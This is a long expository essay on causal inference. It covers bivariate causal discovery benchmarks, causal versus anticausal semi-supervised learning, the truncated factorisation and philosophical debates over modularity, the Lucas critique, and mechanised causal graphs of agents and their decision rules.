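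The original additive-noise method chose the right direction 63% of the time (±10 percentage points), compared with 50% for guessing. On a measure that accounts for the method's confidence in each answer, it scored 0.74, where chance is 0.5. On simulated data, this method and its close variants were correct up to 85% of the time, even though the simulations violated some of the methods' assumptions.

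Information-geometric causal inference, another family of methods, relies more directly on the information claim. If Y is a function of X without any noise, and the values of X are spread out without regard to the function, then values of Y bunch up where the function is flat. P(y) therefore carries information about the function that P(x) lacks. Earlier papers had reported accuracies of around 80% for this approach, but Mooij and colleagues found that results varied greatly with the details of implementation. Two of the original versions still beat chance on the larger benchmark, though by less than in earlier tests, and adding a tiny amount of noise could reduce their accuracy to chance. One of the best versions used only the ratio between each variable's standard deviation and its range. This suggests that a method can do well on the benchmark by picking up on how variables were measured,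 such as where their ranges were cut off, rather than on any independence between mechanisms.

None of these results was statistically significant once Mooij and colleagues allowed for the number of methods they had tried. They estimated that they would need about 120 independent pairs for an accuracy of 65% to be significant, more than three times as many as they had.

More than a decade later, the shortage of data has hardly changed. The collection, now usually called the Tübingen dataset, has 108 pairs. In December 2025, Brogueira and Figueiredo reported running nine methods on it in *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability*, with accuracies between 39.7% and 71.5%. SLOPE, which approximates Kolmogorov complexity, scored highest, and bQCD, another method based on complexity, was close behind at 70.0%. A version of the additive-noise method scored lowest,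 after they replaced its original independence test with a faster one. Its drop from 63% to below chance shows how much these results depend on implementation details.

Brogueira and Figueiredo argue that researchers should think of such data as exchangeable rather than i.i.d., because we rarely know the mechanism or the distribution of the unmeasured factors. They judged that 74.4% of the collection fits this description, 10.3% has no clear unmeasured factor with an unknown distribution, and the remaining 15.3% consists of time series.

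To support their argument, they generated artificial pairs from an extended version of the causal de Finetti model, choosing the hidden parameters once for each dataset. They weighted the different types of artificial data so that the nine methods scored about as well on them as on the Tübingen pairs. When they left out each method in turn and predicted its accuracy from weights fitted to the other eight, the predictions were off by about 5 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 for the closest of four existing artificial collections. They also trained a neural network, SynthNN, on the artificial data alone. It was right about 67% of the time on the real pairs, which ranks it in the middle of the methods compared.

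This is good evidence that the artificial data resemble the real pairs, but weaker evidence for exchangeability. Each Tübingen pair is a single dataset with one draw of the hidden parameters. Given those parameters, its observations are i.i.d., so they can't show whether the parameters might have been different. Brogueira and Figueiredo acknowledge that the cross-sample test is impossible here. The 74.4% is therefore a judgement about what researchers know, not a measurement. The real pairs also had some influence on SynthNN, because its performance guided one of the settings used to weight the artificial data.

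The network's success may have more to do with the range of functions in its training data, which included straight lines, exponentials, logarithms and power laws. A network that has seen thousands of typical mechanisms can recognise another one, much as the person in Lange and Kording's dark room relies on old switches to understand a new one.

### When unlabelled data help

The information claim also leads to a prediction about semi-supervised learning, in which a system learns from a small number of labelled examples, which pair an input with the right answer, and a large number of inputs without answers. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) argues that the unlabelled inputs should help when the system predicts a cause from its effect, but not when it predicts an effect from its cause.

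In the clinic example, suppose a system has to predict infections from test results, and has thousands of test results but few confirmed diagnoses. It can see that 26% of the results are positive, which is enough to work out that a positive test means a 69% chance of infection. Now suppose it has to predict test results from infections, and has thousands of diagnoses but few test results. It can work out from the diagnoses that the infection rate is 20%, but this leaves the test's error rate as uncertain as before.

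Predicting causes from effects is common in machine learning. When someone writes a 7, their intention to write it causes the image, so a program that reads handwriting is inferring a cause. The usual justifications for semi-supervised learning fit this kind of prediction. One of them, the cluster assumption, is that inputs in the same cluster tend to have the same label. This links P(input) to P(label | input), and the information claim rules out such a link when the input is the cause.

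Schölkopf and colleagues tested the prediction on results other researchers had published. They sorted the datasets into two groups: those whose inputs were mainly causes of the answer, and those whose inputs included effects of the answer or variables that shared a cause with it. They left some datasets unclassified.

In a benchmark of eight classification datasets, only one was causal, meaning that its inputs were causes of the label. Unlabelled data made no significant difference to accuracy on that dataset but improved it on most of the others. In a collection of 26 datasets, three were causal. Self-training, in which a classifier learns from its own predictions on unlabelled inputs, didn't significantly help with any of those three but did help with several of the rest.

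The clearest result came from 31 datasets in which the answer was a number, which were sorted by causal direction before the analysis. Unlabelled data reduced the error in all seven datasets in which the answer was a cause of some of the inputs. The p-value was 0.0156, the lowest that a two-sided version of the test can give with seven datasets. In the nine datasets in which the inputs were causes, unlabelled data usually made little improvement, and the p-value was 0.65.

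These results are in the predicted direction, but they include only 13 causal datasets, and failing to find a benefit in so few doesn't show that there isn't one. Schölkopf and colleagues call the sorting subjective and the analysis preliminary. The two groups could also differ in other ways. For example, datasets whose inputs are effects might have more distinct clusters.

Later work has mostly supported the prediction. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen report that similar results hold in natural language processing. *On Causality in Domain Adaptation and Semi-Supervised Learning* (2022) includes a simulation of predicting a cause from its effects, in which the avoidable error shrank towards zero as unlabelled data increased. But the simulation assumed a causal model from the start, so it illustrates the theory and doesn't test it on real data.

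Unlabelled causes could still be useful even if the prediction had held in every case examined. The prediction concerns how accurately we can estimate P(y | x). A system that can only learn a rough approximation may still benefit from knowing which inputs are common, because mistakes on those matter most. The prediction also applies only where the mechanisms are independent. If every clinic with an 80% infection rate bought the more accurate test and every other clinic kept the cheaper one, we could infer a test's error rate from the clinic's infection rate alone, and unlabelled diagnoses would help to predict test results.

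## Modularity and prediction after an intervention

Causal models have to predict the effects of interventions that nobody has tried. In the three-variable sprinkler model, we can leave each variable alone, set it to its first value or set it to its second. That makes 27 combinations, including the one with no intervention, and each has its own joint distribution. Probability theory doesn't connect these distributions, so without further assumptions we would need 37 numbers to describe them all. With ten yes-or-no variables there would be 59,049 distributions.

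The sprinkler model needs only seven numbers (one for the season, two for the sprinkler and four for the grass) because it uses the same three mechanisms in every calculation. This is legitimate only if the system is modular, meaning that we can replace one mechanism without changing the others. The influence claim implies modularity wherever we can change the mechanisms one at a time.

### The truncated factorisation

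The general formula for a hard intervention is the truncated factorisation. If we set a group of variables X to the values x, then

P(v | do(X = x)) = ∏ P(vᵢ | paᵢ), taken over the variables Vᵢ outside X

for every combination of values v that agrees with x. All other combinations have probability zero. Bareinboim, Brito and Pearl, in *Local Characterizations of Causal Bayesian Networks*, derive the formula from three assumptions:

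1. After the intervention, the distribution still factorises according to the graph.
2. The intervention works, so the variables in X take the values x with probability 1.
3. For every variable outside X, P(vᵢ | paᵢ) is the same after the intervention as before.

Write Pₓ for the distribution after the intervention. By the first assumption, Pₓ(v) is the product of Pₓ(vᵢ | paᵢ) over all the variables. By the second, the factors for the variables in X all equal 1 and drop out, leaving

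Pₓ(v) = ∏ Pₓ(vᵢ | paᵢ), taken over the variables Vᵢ outside X

This is not yet useful, because every factor describes the world after the intervention, from which we have no data. The last step replaces each Pₓ(vᵢ | paᵢ) with P(vᵢ | paᵢ), which we can estimate from observational data. This step needs the influence claim. Bareinboim and colleagues also prove the converse, that if the formula is right for every intervention, the third assumption must be true.

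Predicting the effect of a soft intervention involves the same step. If somebody covers the lawn with a plastic sheet, the formula predicts that the sprinkler will still run on 45% of days. This is right if a timer controls the sprinkler, but not if an attentive gardener does.

Modularity also helps us choose between graphs that fit the same data. Bareinboim and colleagues give the example of fire and smoke. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a building is on fire 1% of the time, and that it is smoky 90% of the time when it is on fire and 2% of the time when it is not. When there is smoke, the probability of fire is 31%. If the correct graph were smoke → fire, this 31% would be part of the mechanism that determines whether there is a fire, and it would stay the same if somebody used a machine to fill the building with smoke. But the probability would fall to 1%, so modularity rules that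 graph out.

A factor can also change because the model leaves out a variable. *Causal invariance and identifiability for interventions in multi-state models* (2026), which models people moving between conditions such as untreated, treated and dead, assumes that mechanisms stay the same only in the full model, including its unobserved variables. Suppose that 40% of frail patients and 10% of robust ones die without treatment. A hospital has 50 of each, and its doctors treat 40 of the frail and 10 of the robust. The death rate among the untreated is then 16%. If treatment becomes impossible, this rate rises to 25%, because a larger share of the untreated are now frail. Someone who couldn't observe frailty might think that a mechanism had changed in response, even though the risk to each kind of patient stayed the same.

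### What the derivation leaves out

The derivation compares each mechanism only with itself, before and after the intervention, so it never uses the information claim. The formula therefore works for the gardening firm's two timers, even though their settings tend to match. Johnston, Ong and Williamson (2025), in *Decision making, symmetry and structure*, similarly treat the independence of mechanisms and the use of interventions to predict the results of choices as logically separate assumptions.

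The information claim becomes useful when we don't know the mechanisms and have data from several systems. Suppose a laboratory sends a sample it knows is infected to one of the clinics from the earlier example, where a test's error rate is equally likely to be 10% or 30%. The sample will test positive with probability 80%. But if an infected patient at the same clinic has just tested negative, the error rate is more likely to be 30%, and the probability falls to 75%. The ordinary formula doesn't allow for this, because it assumes that the samples are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Do Finetti*, derive a version that averages over the unknown mechanisms. This version uses the information claim, which lets us ignore the clinic's infection rate when we predict the test result. If clinics with more infections tended to have better tests, the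 infection rate would be relevant too.

Johnston and colleagues find another use for the information claim. They imagine an author deciding whether to write science fiction or romance, with data on the genres and sales of other people's books. A causal model might predict the effect of setting the genre to romance, but the author can only try to write a romance novel, and may be bad at it. Johnston and colleagues prove that we can treat such a choice as an intervention under certain conditions. One is precedent: people have already done everything the author might do, in all the relevant circumstances, and the data include the results. The data must also show a suitable conditional independence, and a technical condition must ensure that this independence is not a coincidence. A version of the independent mechanisms assumption can justify the technical condition, so the information claim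 can help support predictions about interventions, though only in combination with other assumptions.

### Autonomy in economics

Economists were discussing modularity, under the name of autonomy, by the 1930s. In a 1938 memorandum on Jan Tinbergen's statistical studies of business cycles for the League of Nations, the economist Ragnar Frisch warned that an equation could fit past data well and still fail when another part of the economy changed. An equation was more autonomous if it would still hold under more of these changes.

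Trygve Haavelmo, who had studied under Frisch, developed the idea in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944). His example was a car on a flat, dry road. By testing the car, we could find a precise relationship between the position of the accelerator pedal and the car's top speed, and use it to choose our speed. But the relationship would fail if anything changed in the engine or the road. It has little autonomy because it depends on many other relationships at once, whereas the laws governing the engine's parts have much more autonomy.

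A small market model shows the difference in equations. Suppose buyers demand 12 − p units of a crop at price p, and farmers supply p + r units, where r is rainfall. Setting demand equal to supply gives p = 6 − 0.5r, so each extra unit of rain lowers the price by 0.5. Now suppose buyers find a substitute for the crop, and demand becomes 12 − 3p. The price is then 3 − 0.25r. The effect of rain on the price has halved, although the farmers' equation hasn't changed. Someone who recorded only rainfall and prices would have found a reliable pattern but could not have known that it depended on the buyers.

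John Aldrich's *Autonomy* (1989) traces the concept from Frisch to Haavelmo and later econometricians. Pearl, who later adopted the idea, seems to have become surer of it over time. In *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption*, Soares, Koukorinis and colleagues (2026) point out that the first edition of his book *Causality* introduces an appeal to autonomy with "I believe", which the second edition changes to "of course". Soares and colleagues are more doubtful. Methods for finding causal graphs usually assume that we could intervene on every variable, which they think is hard to defend in many applications because it is often unclear what intervening on a variable would mean.

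### Hausman and Woodward's argument

The philosophers Daniel Hausman and James Woodward defend modularity as part of what it means for one thing to cause another. They rely on Woodward's definition of an intervention, which Evans and Shrapnel summarise in four conditions in *The Two Sides of Interventionist Causation*. An intervention on X to test whether X affects Y must (1) cause X, (2) cut X off from its other causes, (3) have no causal connection to Y except through X, and (4) be statistically independent of anything that affects Y by a route that doesn't include X. Giving somebody a pill fails the third condition if the patient feels better just from being looked after.

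Their case for modularity goes roughly as follows:

1. X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y.
2. In a complete and correct model, each equation describes a distinct mechanism, which connects one variable to its direct causes.
3. Two mechanisms are distinct only if it is possible to interfere with one without interfering with the other.
4. An intervention on X interferes only with the mechanism of X, so it leaves the other equations unchanged.

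Hausman and Woodward (1999), in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, go on to argue from modularity to the causal Markov condition, which says that each variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents. Suppose X does not cause Y:

1. By modularity, intervening on X makes no difference to the probabilities of Y once we know Y's parents.
2. Each variable also has causes that the model omits. The model omits no common causes, so these extra causes are independent of one another.
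3. Once we know the parents of X, any remaining variation in X comes from its own omitted causes. These act like an intervention, because they can affect Y only through X.
4. This variation therefore makes no difference to Y either, so X and Y are independent given their parents.

In the sprinkler example, a jammed valve has the same effect as a person switching the sprinkler off. Neither affects the rain, which is why knowing whether the sprinkler is on doesn't help us predict rain once we know the season. Evans and Shrapnel find the same combination of ideas in Pearl's work, where independent noise and the possibility of local interventions together guarantee the Markov condition.

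Daniel Steel's *Comment on Hausman & Woodward on the causal Markov condition* (2006) objects that the argument's conclusion is much weaker than the Markov condition, and that the argument is also invalid. Steel gives two reasons why it is invalid. First, modularity, as Hausman and Woodward state it, concerns variables two at a time. If we toss two fair coins and write down whether they match, the result is independent of each coin separately, but the two coins together determine it. The Markov condition has to rule out dependence on whole groups of variables, which pairwise independence can't do. Second, Hausman and Woodward's interventions cut X off from its parents, whereas a variable's omitted causes usually act alongside its parents. For example, low water pressure makes a sprinkler less likely to run in any season. The third step therefore needs more support. Steel thinks that reformulating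 modularity would make the argument valid, but doubts that it would teach us much about why the Markov condition holds.

Nancy Cartwright, modularity's most persistent critic, had already found gaps in the argument. Hausman and Woodward (2004), in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, acknowledged some of them and offered a new version of the argument. Cartwright (2006), in *From metaphysics to method*, replied that their proof was still invalid and that its premise didn't require that we can use causes to manipulate their effects. On her reading, the premise is only that a relationship is causal if it passes a particular kind of test.

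Cartwright's best-known counterexample to the Markov condition is a chemical factory. Its process makes the desired chemical with probability 0.8 and releases a pollutant exactly when it succeeds. When the process runs, the two products appear together 80% of the time, rather than the 64% expected if they were independent given that it was running. This challenges the second step, because a single chance event inside the process produces both the chemical and the pollutant.

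Hausman and Woodward doubt that chancy by-products usually violate the causal Markov condition. One possible reply is that a more detailed description of the process would include some event that explains why the two products appear together. This is plausible for factories, where apparent chance may just be ignorance of the details, but much less convincing for quantum particles, which are random even under a complete description according to some interpretations of physics. Hausman and Woodward (2004), in *Manipulation and the causal Markov condition*, also argue that violations would conflict with the widely shared expectation that correlations don't arise spontaneously. That expectation is a good reason to look for a hidden cause, though there may not be one.

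### Toasters and sealed devices

Cartwright also rejects the premise that we can always interfere with mechanisms separately. *Modularity* (Cartwright, 2001) distinguishes two ways a system might be modular. In the first, there could be another system with the same laws, except that one is replaced by a law setting the chosen variable to any value we liked. In the second, each variable in the existing system already has its own cause, which can change that variable without directly affecting any other. She uses her examples to argue against the second.

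One of Cartwright's counterexamples to modularity is an ordinary toaster. As the toaster heats up, a sensor expands until it touches a plate and completes a circuit. An electromagnet then pulls back a catch and releases a lever, which pushes up the rack holding the toast and breaks the circuit. The lever's movement clearly causes the rack's movement. But the rack is bolted to the lever, so nothing can move the rack independently while the toaster is intact. Cartwright adds that if modularity were universal, nobody could build a bomb that was impossible to defuse, or seal a device in a vacuum so that changing one part always affected the rest. If such devices are possible, a believer in universal modularity has to say that their parts don't cause one another to move, even though they seem to.

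Hausman replies that a complete list of causes includes helpful conditions and the absence of disturbances, and that two effects will rarely share all of these. The bolts, for example, help to move the rack but not to break the circuit. Cartwright answers that the bolts are part of what makes the object a toaster of this design. They explain why its causal laws hold, but they aren't among the causes those laws describe. Even if we counted them as causes, loosening them wouldn't let us put the rack in any position we chose. Most disturbances don't give us this kind of control either, because they destroy the connection between cause and effect instead of adding to or subtracting from the effect.

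Pearl defends modularity by arguing that counterfactuals would be ambiguous without it. For example, we might ask whether the circuit would have stayed closed if the rack had stayed down. Pearl's rule is to hold the rack down and leave the lever's mechanism alone, which implies that the circuit would still have broken. Cartwright points out that a different rule, which changes the rack by changing the lever, is just as unambiguous and gives the opposite answer. Pearl could reply that only his rule correctly implies that the rack doesn't affect the circuit. Cartwright would accept this for modular systems, but she denies that a good test for causes in some systems has to work in all of them.

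She also argues that experimenters can manage without modularity. Suppose that a treatment raises the level of a drug in the blood by 2 units and improves a patient's health score by 10 points, of which 4 come from the patient's optimism about being treated. Each unit of the drug then adds (10 − 4)/2 = 3 points. Medical researchers estimate the effect of optimism by giving other patients a placebo, and then subtract it. They need to assume that the placebo affects patients' optimism about as much as the real treatment does, but they don't need a cause that affects only the drug level.

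Cartwright is right that causation doesn't require every part to be separately adjustable, but her devices are a weak objection to the truncated factorisation. If nothing can move the rack without the lever, there is no such intervention for the formula to predict wrongly, and we could simply treat the lever and rack as a single variable. Evans and Shrapnel likewise say that we can choose how finely to divide a system so that its relationships are modular enough for the interventions that interest us. The gardener is a more serious problem. We can easily cover a lawn without touching the gardener, but the prediction is still wrong because the gardener finds out and responds.

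### The Lucas critique

The best-known failure of this kind comes from macroeconomics. In the 1960s and early 1970s, economists compared government policies using large systems of equations estimated from past data. They changed the equations that described policy and kept the rest the same. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that this procedure was unsound because many of the remaining equations described people's decisions, and sensible people decide differently under different policies.

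Suppose that output rises above its normal level only when inflation is higher than people expected:

output gap = 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

where all three are percentages. Suppose also that the central bank has aimed for 2% for many years. Inflation has sometimes been a little higher or lower, but nobody could predict when, so people always expect 2%. An economist who records only inflation and output will find that they fit

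output gap = 0.5 × inflation − 1

This equation fits the past perfectly. According to it, inflation of 4% raises output by 1%, which is correct if the inflation comes as a surprise. The economist might therefore recommend 4% inflation every year. But once 4% is the norm, people expect it, the surprise disappears, and the output gap is zero. The equation that fits the new data is

output gap = 0.5 × inflation − 2

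The bank changed only its own rule for setting inflation, but the constant in the output equation changed from −1 to −2, because it depended on what people expected and therefore on the bank's policy. In Lucas's general notation, λ stands for the parameters of the policy and θ for those of people's behaviour. Economists had treated θ as a constant when they should have written it as θ(λ).

The truncated factorisation gives the right answer for a single year of unexpected inflation, but the wrong one for a permanent change that people know about. Using it for the permanent change is like assuming that the umbrella carrier will keep the old rule after moving to a rainier town. Evans and Shrapnel note that modularity is always relative to a range of interventions and background conditions. Here the range includes small, unexpected changes but not announced changes of policy. Lucas similarly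 accepted that the existing models could be good at short-term forecasting, but denied that this made them useful for comparing policies.

His remedy was to look for the parts of the economy that policy doesn't change, usually summed up as tastes (what people want) and technology (what they can produce). A model should keep these fixed and work out people's decision rules again for each policy. In the example, this means keeping the equation for surprise inflation and adding a rule for expectations, such as one where people expect the average inflation the policy produces. The model then predicts an output gap of 1% for a one-year surprise and zero for a permanent change.

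It can be hard to tell how deep a model needs to go. Even the 0.5 in the example may depend on policy, for a reason Lucas gives in his own model of inflation and output. Suppose producers raise output by 1% when the price of their own product rises by 1% relative to other prices. They can see their own price but not the general price level, so they have to guess how much of an unexpected increase is due to general inflation. If surprises in relative prices and in general inflation are equally variable and follow bell curves, their best guess is half. Each 1% of surprise inflation then looks like a 0.5% rise in relative prices and raises output by 0.5%. Now suppose policy becomes erratic and the variance of general inflation triples. Producers' best guess is now that three quarters of any unexpected increase is general inflation, so the response falls to 0.25%. It falls because they interpret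 price increases differently, although their willingness to supply hasn't changed.

The remedy also requires us to predict how people will respond, which depends on what they know. If people only half believe the announcement and expect 3%, inflation of 4% will raise output by 0.5%. Lucas concluded that policymakers who want to forecast the public's response have to take the public into their confidence. Economists may also misidentify tastes and technology. When Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer tested several models in 2003, they found that some with explicit expectations were less stable across changes in monetary policy than an older kind without them. This shows that including decision-makers in a model isn't enough if their decision rules are wrong, though it doesn't refute Lucas's argument.

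### Modularity and invariance as separate assumptions

*Towards Realistic Models of Change* (Beretta, 2026) divides the assumption into three parts that can fail separately. The first is that a mechanism depends only on the actual values of its inputs, not on features of their distribution, such as the average. The second, which Beretta calls modularity, is that mechanisms don't interact with one another. The third, interventional invariance, is that mechanisms stay the same after an intervention unless the intervention acts on them directly. This third part is the one the truncated factorisation needs.

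Beretta illustrates the first assumption with a competition that selects the ten best candidates. If everyone's score rises by five points, the same ten people win, so a candidate's result can't depend on their own score alone. A model of the inflation example fails in a similar way if it leaves out expectations. The same 4% inflation raises output by 1% under one policy and has no effect under another, because people respond to average inflation.

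The other two assumptions, modularity and interventional invariance, differ in whether anyone has intervened. In Beretta's examples, an immune system that changes its response to a virus over time violates modularity, and a virus that adapts to a vaccine violates interventional invariance. Systems that don't make decisions can therefore adapt too. In economics, people who are still learning about an existing policy violate modularity, and people who respond to a new policy violate interventional invariance.

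*What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) does not separate these ideas. It looks for the causes of a variable Y by comparing data from several environments. It defines modularity as the assumption that no environment intervenes on Y's equation, and takes this to mean that the equation and the distribution of its noise are the same everywhere. But the equation could also differ because Y is somebody's decision and that person knows which environment they are in. The method could then reject the true causes of the decision because their relationship with Y wasn't stable, even though nobody had intervened on Y.

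To test a model, we have to say in advance which actions correspond to which interventions. Otherwise, we could try to rescue modularity after a failed prediction by redescribing the intervention. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, illustrate this problem with a dialogue. Sofia believes that A causes B, so she predicts that setting B to 5 will leave A unchanged. Omar does something that sets B to 5, but A changes too. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well, and she accepts his experiment only when the result matches her prediction. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that if we use the model's own definition of an intervention to decide which actions count, no experiment can refute any model that fits the observational data.

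An economist could similarly say that the central bank intervened on both inflation and expectations by announcing a 4% target. The truncated factorisation would then give the right answer if the economist put in the new expectations. But the economist needed to predict those expectations, and the formula doesn't determine them.

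## Letting only decision rules depend on other mechanisms

To predict how the public will respond to a new inflation target, an economist needs a model in which people's decision rules can depend on the central bank's. Pearl suggested something similar for the hoarding consumers. Researchers have since extended this idea to every variable in a causal graph by treating each variable's mechanism as a variable too, and drawing arrows between mechanisms to show which respond to which. We can then allow some kinds of dependence between mechanisms and rule out others, whereas ICM rules out all of them.

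### A gardener's mechanisms

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues explain the idea with a gardener called Mr Jones, who turns on his sprinkler because he likes green grass. If the grass didn't need water, he probably wouldn't water it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the grass is green with probability 0.9 if he waters it and 0.3 if he doesn't. Green grass gives him a utility of 1, brown grass gives him 0, and watering subtracts 0.2. The ordinary graph has three nodes, which are the decision to water (K), whether the grass is green (G) and his utility (U). The arrows are K → G, G → U and K → U, the last because watering also affects his utility directly.

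A mechanised causal graph adds a mechanism variable for each node:

- M_K is Mr Jones's decision rule, such as "always water".
- M_G is the pair of probabilities 0.9 and 0.3, which depends on the type of grass.
- M_U is how much he values green grass and how much watering costs him.

Each mechanism variable has an arrow to the node it governs. K, G and U are now called object-level variables, to distinguish them from the mechanism variables.

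The graph also needs two mechanism edges, M_G → M_K and M_U → M_K, because Mr Jones's rule depends on the type of grass and on what he wants. The edge M_G → M_K runs in the opposite direction to K → G, the effect of watering on the grass, because whether he waters depends on what that effect is. MacDermott and colleagues call this backwards causality, but nothing travels back in time, since Mr Jones knows what his grass is like before he chooses a rule.

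*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) forbids loops among the object-level variables but allows them among the mechanism variables. Allowing these loops matters when there are several agents. For example, two competing firms may each set their prices based on the other's pricing rule.

### Changing the grass

With the original grass, the expected utility is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 for watering and 0.3 for not watering, so Mr Jones waters every day. If a hardier grass replaces it, the probability of green grass is still 0.9 with water but rises to 0.85 without it. The expected utility of not watering is then 0.85, so he should stop watering.

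| | Watering | Grass is green | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old grass | Every day | 90% | 0.70 |
| New grass, old rule | Every day | 90% | 0.70 |
| New grass, new rule | Never | 85% | 0.85 |

The truncated factorisation gives the second row, so it predicts that the change will not affect anything we can see. If Mr Jones adapts, the sprinkler never runs again and the lawn is green slightly less often than before, even though the new grass is hardier. He is still better off, because he saves 0.2 a day on watering and loses only 0.05 in greenness.

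Each forecast is right for a different kind of intervention. An object-level intervention changes a variable after agents have fixed their decision rules, so they cannot adapt to it. If a neighbour sprays the lawn with green paint one morning, Mr Jones's rule stays the same. A mechanism intervention changes a mechanism before agents settle their rules, so they can adapt. If someone tells Mr Jones about the new grass before he plans his watering, he can choose a different rule. Hammond and colleagues call these post-policy and pre-policy interventions, respectively. In the inflation example, a surprise rise in inflation is an object-level intervention, and an announced change of target is a mechanism intervention.

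The difference between "before" and "after" lies in what agents know when they choose their rules, so the words can be misleading. If somebody secretly replaced the turf during the winter, Mr Jones would keep watering in the spring, and the second row of the table would be the right forecast. Kenton and colleagues illustrate the distinction by imagining the same situation repeated over many rounds. A mechanism intervention lasts through all the rounds, so an agent can learn about it, while an object-level intervention happens in a single round after the agent has finished learning.

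Learning isn't always automatic, though. Mr Jones waters the old grass every day and sees a green lawn 90% of the time. If he keeps watering the new grass, he will still see a green lawn 90% of the time, so he will never find out that he could stop. He has to skip watering occasionally, or somebody has to tell him. Kenton and colleagues therefore assume that experimenters carry out mechanism interventions in a way that lets agents respond appropriately. Someone forecasting the effect of a real change can't assume this, and may need the second row of the table for the first few months and the third row after that.

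If there are no mechanism edges, describing the new grass as a soft intervention on G is equivalent to describing it as setting M_G to a new value. Hammond and colleagues say that the two descriptions are also essentially equivalent when there is only one agent, if that agent remembers enough between decisions, but that they differ when there are several agents. The single-agent claim is hard to reconcile with the example of Mr Jones. He is the only agent and makes only one decision, but a soft intervention on G after he has fixed his rule leaves the lawn green 90% of the time, while setting M_G before he fixes it leaves the lawn green 85% of the time.

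With several agents, some may know about an intervention while others don't. *Causality and Strategic Reasoning* (Fox, 2024) gives the example of a supply chain in which one firm's production breaks down. The effect on the chain depends on how the other firms adapt and on which of them have heard about the breakdown. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) extends the framework so that each agent responds only to the interventions it can see. It also proves that we can build any intervention from four basic operations: fixing an object-level variable, fixing a mechanism variable, adding an object-level variable and removing one.

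### Four assumptions about mechanism edges

A mechanised graph with n object-level variables could have up to n(n − 1) mechanism edges. Researchers have made four assumptions about which of these edges are possible. The table lists the assumptions from strongest to weakest and shows which of three dependences each one allows: Mr Jones's response to the grass, the linkage that flips one sprinkler timer whenever someone flips another, and a virus's evolution in response to a vaccine, in a model that treats the virus's traits as chance nodes.

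| Assumption | Mechanism edges allowed | Gardener | Linked timers | Evolving virus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism edges | None | No | No | No |
| Decision-only dependence | Any that point into a decision rule | Yes | No | No |
| Terminal-edge restriction | Any, but terminal edges must point into a decision rule | Yes | Yes | No |
| No restriction | Any | Yes | Yes | Yes |

One assumption is that no edges connect the mechanism variables. The statistician Philip Dawid drew graphs of this kind in 2002, with a separate parameter variable for each ordinary variable. According to Kenton and colleagues, he acknowledged that the parameters could be linked but did not consider such links. Without these edges, changing one mechanism variable can't affect another, so the graph expresses the influence claim. The information claim also requires that the mechanism variables have no common causes,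 as in *Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation*.

Hammond and colleagues define a mechanised game so that only decision rules can depend on other mechanisms. Every mechanism edge has the form M_V → M_D, where D is a decision and V is any other variable. V can itself be a decision, so agents can respond to one another's decision rules. The mechanisms of chance and utility nodes have no parents. This assumption is plausible in the garden example. More expensive water changes how the grass grows only if somebody decides to treat the grass differently, and the graph already contains that decision.

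Kenton and colleagues use a weaker assumption, the terminal-edge restriction, which depends on why a mechanism responds to other mechanisms. To find out why, they use structural mechanism interventions to cut variables off from their effects. Such an intervention gives a variable a mechanism that ignores its object-level parents, and agents know about the change. If we intervene this way on all of a variable's children, the variable no longer affects anything.

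A mechanism edge M_W → M_V is terminal if it meets two conditions:

1. M_V can still respond to M_W when structural mechanism interventions have cut W off from its children.
2. M_V never responds to M_W when structural mechanism interventions have cut V off from its children.

The first condition holds if M_V responds at even one setting of the other mechanisms, but the second must hold for every setting.

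The edge M_U → M_K is terminal. The first condition requires no cuts because utility has no children in the graph, and Mr Jones would certainly change his rule if watering became expensive enough. For the second condition, we make the greenness of the grass and his utility independent of whether he waters. Watering then has no effect on his utility, so he has no reason to respond to changes in M_U.

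The edge M_G → M_K fails the first condition, because Mr Jones won't care what type of grass he has if his utility no longer depends on the grass. So terminal edges start from things an agent values for their own sake, and in this model Mr Jones values the greenness of his grass only because it affects his utility.

The linked timers fail the second condition. Suppose each timer controls the watering of one lawn, and we cover the second lawn so that its timer has no effect. Flipping the first timer still flips the second, because the linkage works whether or not the second timer affects anything. The edge between the timers is therefore not terminal, so the terminal-edge restriction allows it even though neither timer is a decision.

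Under the restriction, only decision rules may have incoming terminal edges, so if a mechanism adapts because of what its variable brings about, that variable must count as a decision. In the example of the evolving virus, resistance to a vaccine spreads because it affects how many copies of itself a virus leaves. If it had no such effect, natural selection would not favour it, and the virus's traits would stop responding to the vaccine. The edge into the traits' mechanism is therefore terminal, so the restriction requires us to model the traits as decisions. Anyone who finds this absurd can treat "decision" as a technical term, but the term then covers much more than deliberate choice.

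Kenton and colleagues identify decisions by experiment, looking for incoming terminal edges, and the terminal-edge restriction is enough for this. It isn't enough for converting a mechanised graph into an influence diagram and back, because an influence diagram cannot record the linkage between the timers. They therefore add the condition that any mechanism with an incoming mechanism edge must also have an incoming terminal edge. Since only decision rules may have incoming terminal edges, the two conditions together imply decision-only dependence, meaning that every mechanism edge points into a decision rule.

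Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, allow any mechanism to respond to any other. An individual mechanism may still be independent, meaning that it stays the same whatever values the others take. They define an agent as a mechanism that always responds rationally to some utility function.

This definition is very permissive. If a utility function gives every outcome the same value, every response is rational, so every mechanism counts as an agent with that utility function. Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that such a description makes no useful predictions. They define a non-trivial agent as one that behaves differently in at least two situations, which excludes all independent mechanisms. But it doesn't exclude the second linked timer, which behaves differently when someone flips the first. Its responses are still rational under a constant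 utility function, so it counts as a non-trivial agent. To distinguish the timer from Mr Jones, we would have to limit the utility functions that count, or use something like the second condition for terminal edges.

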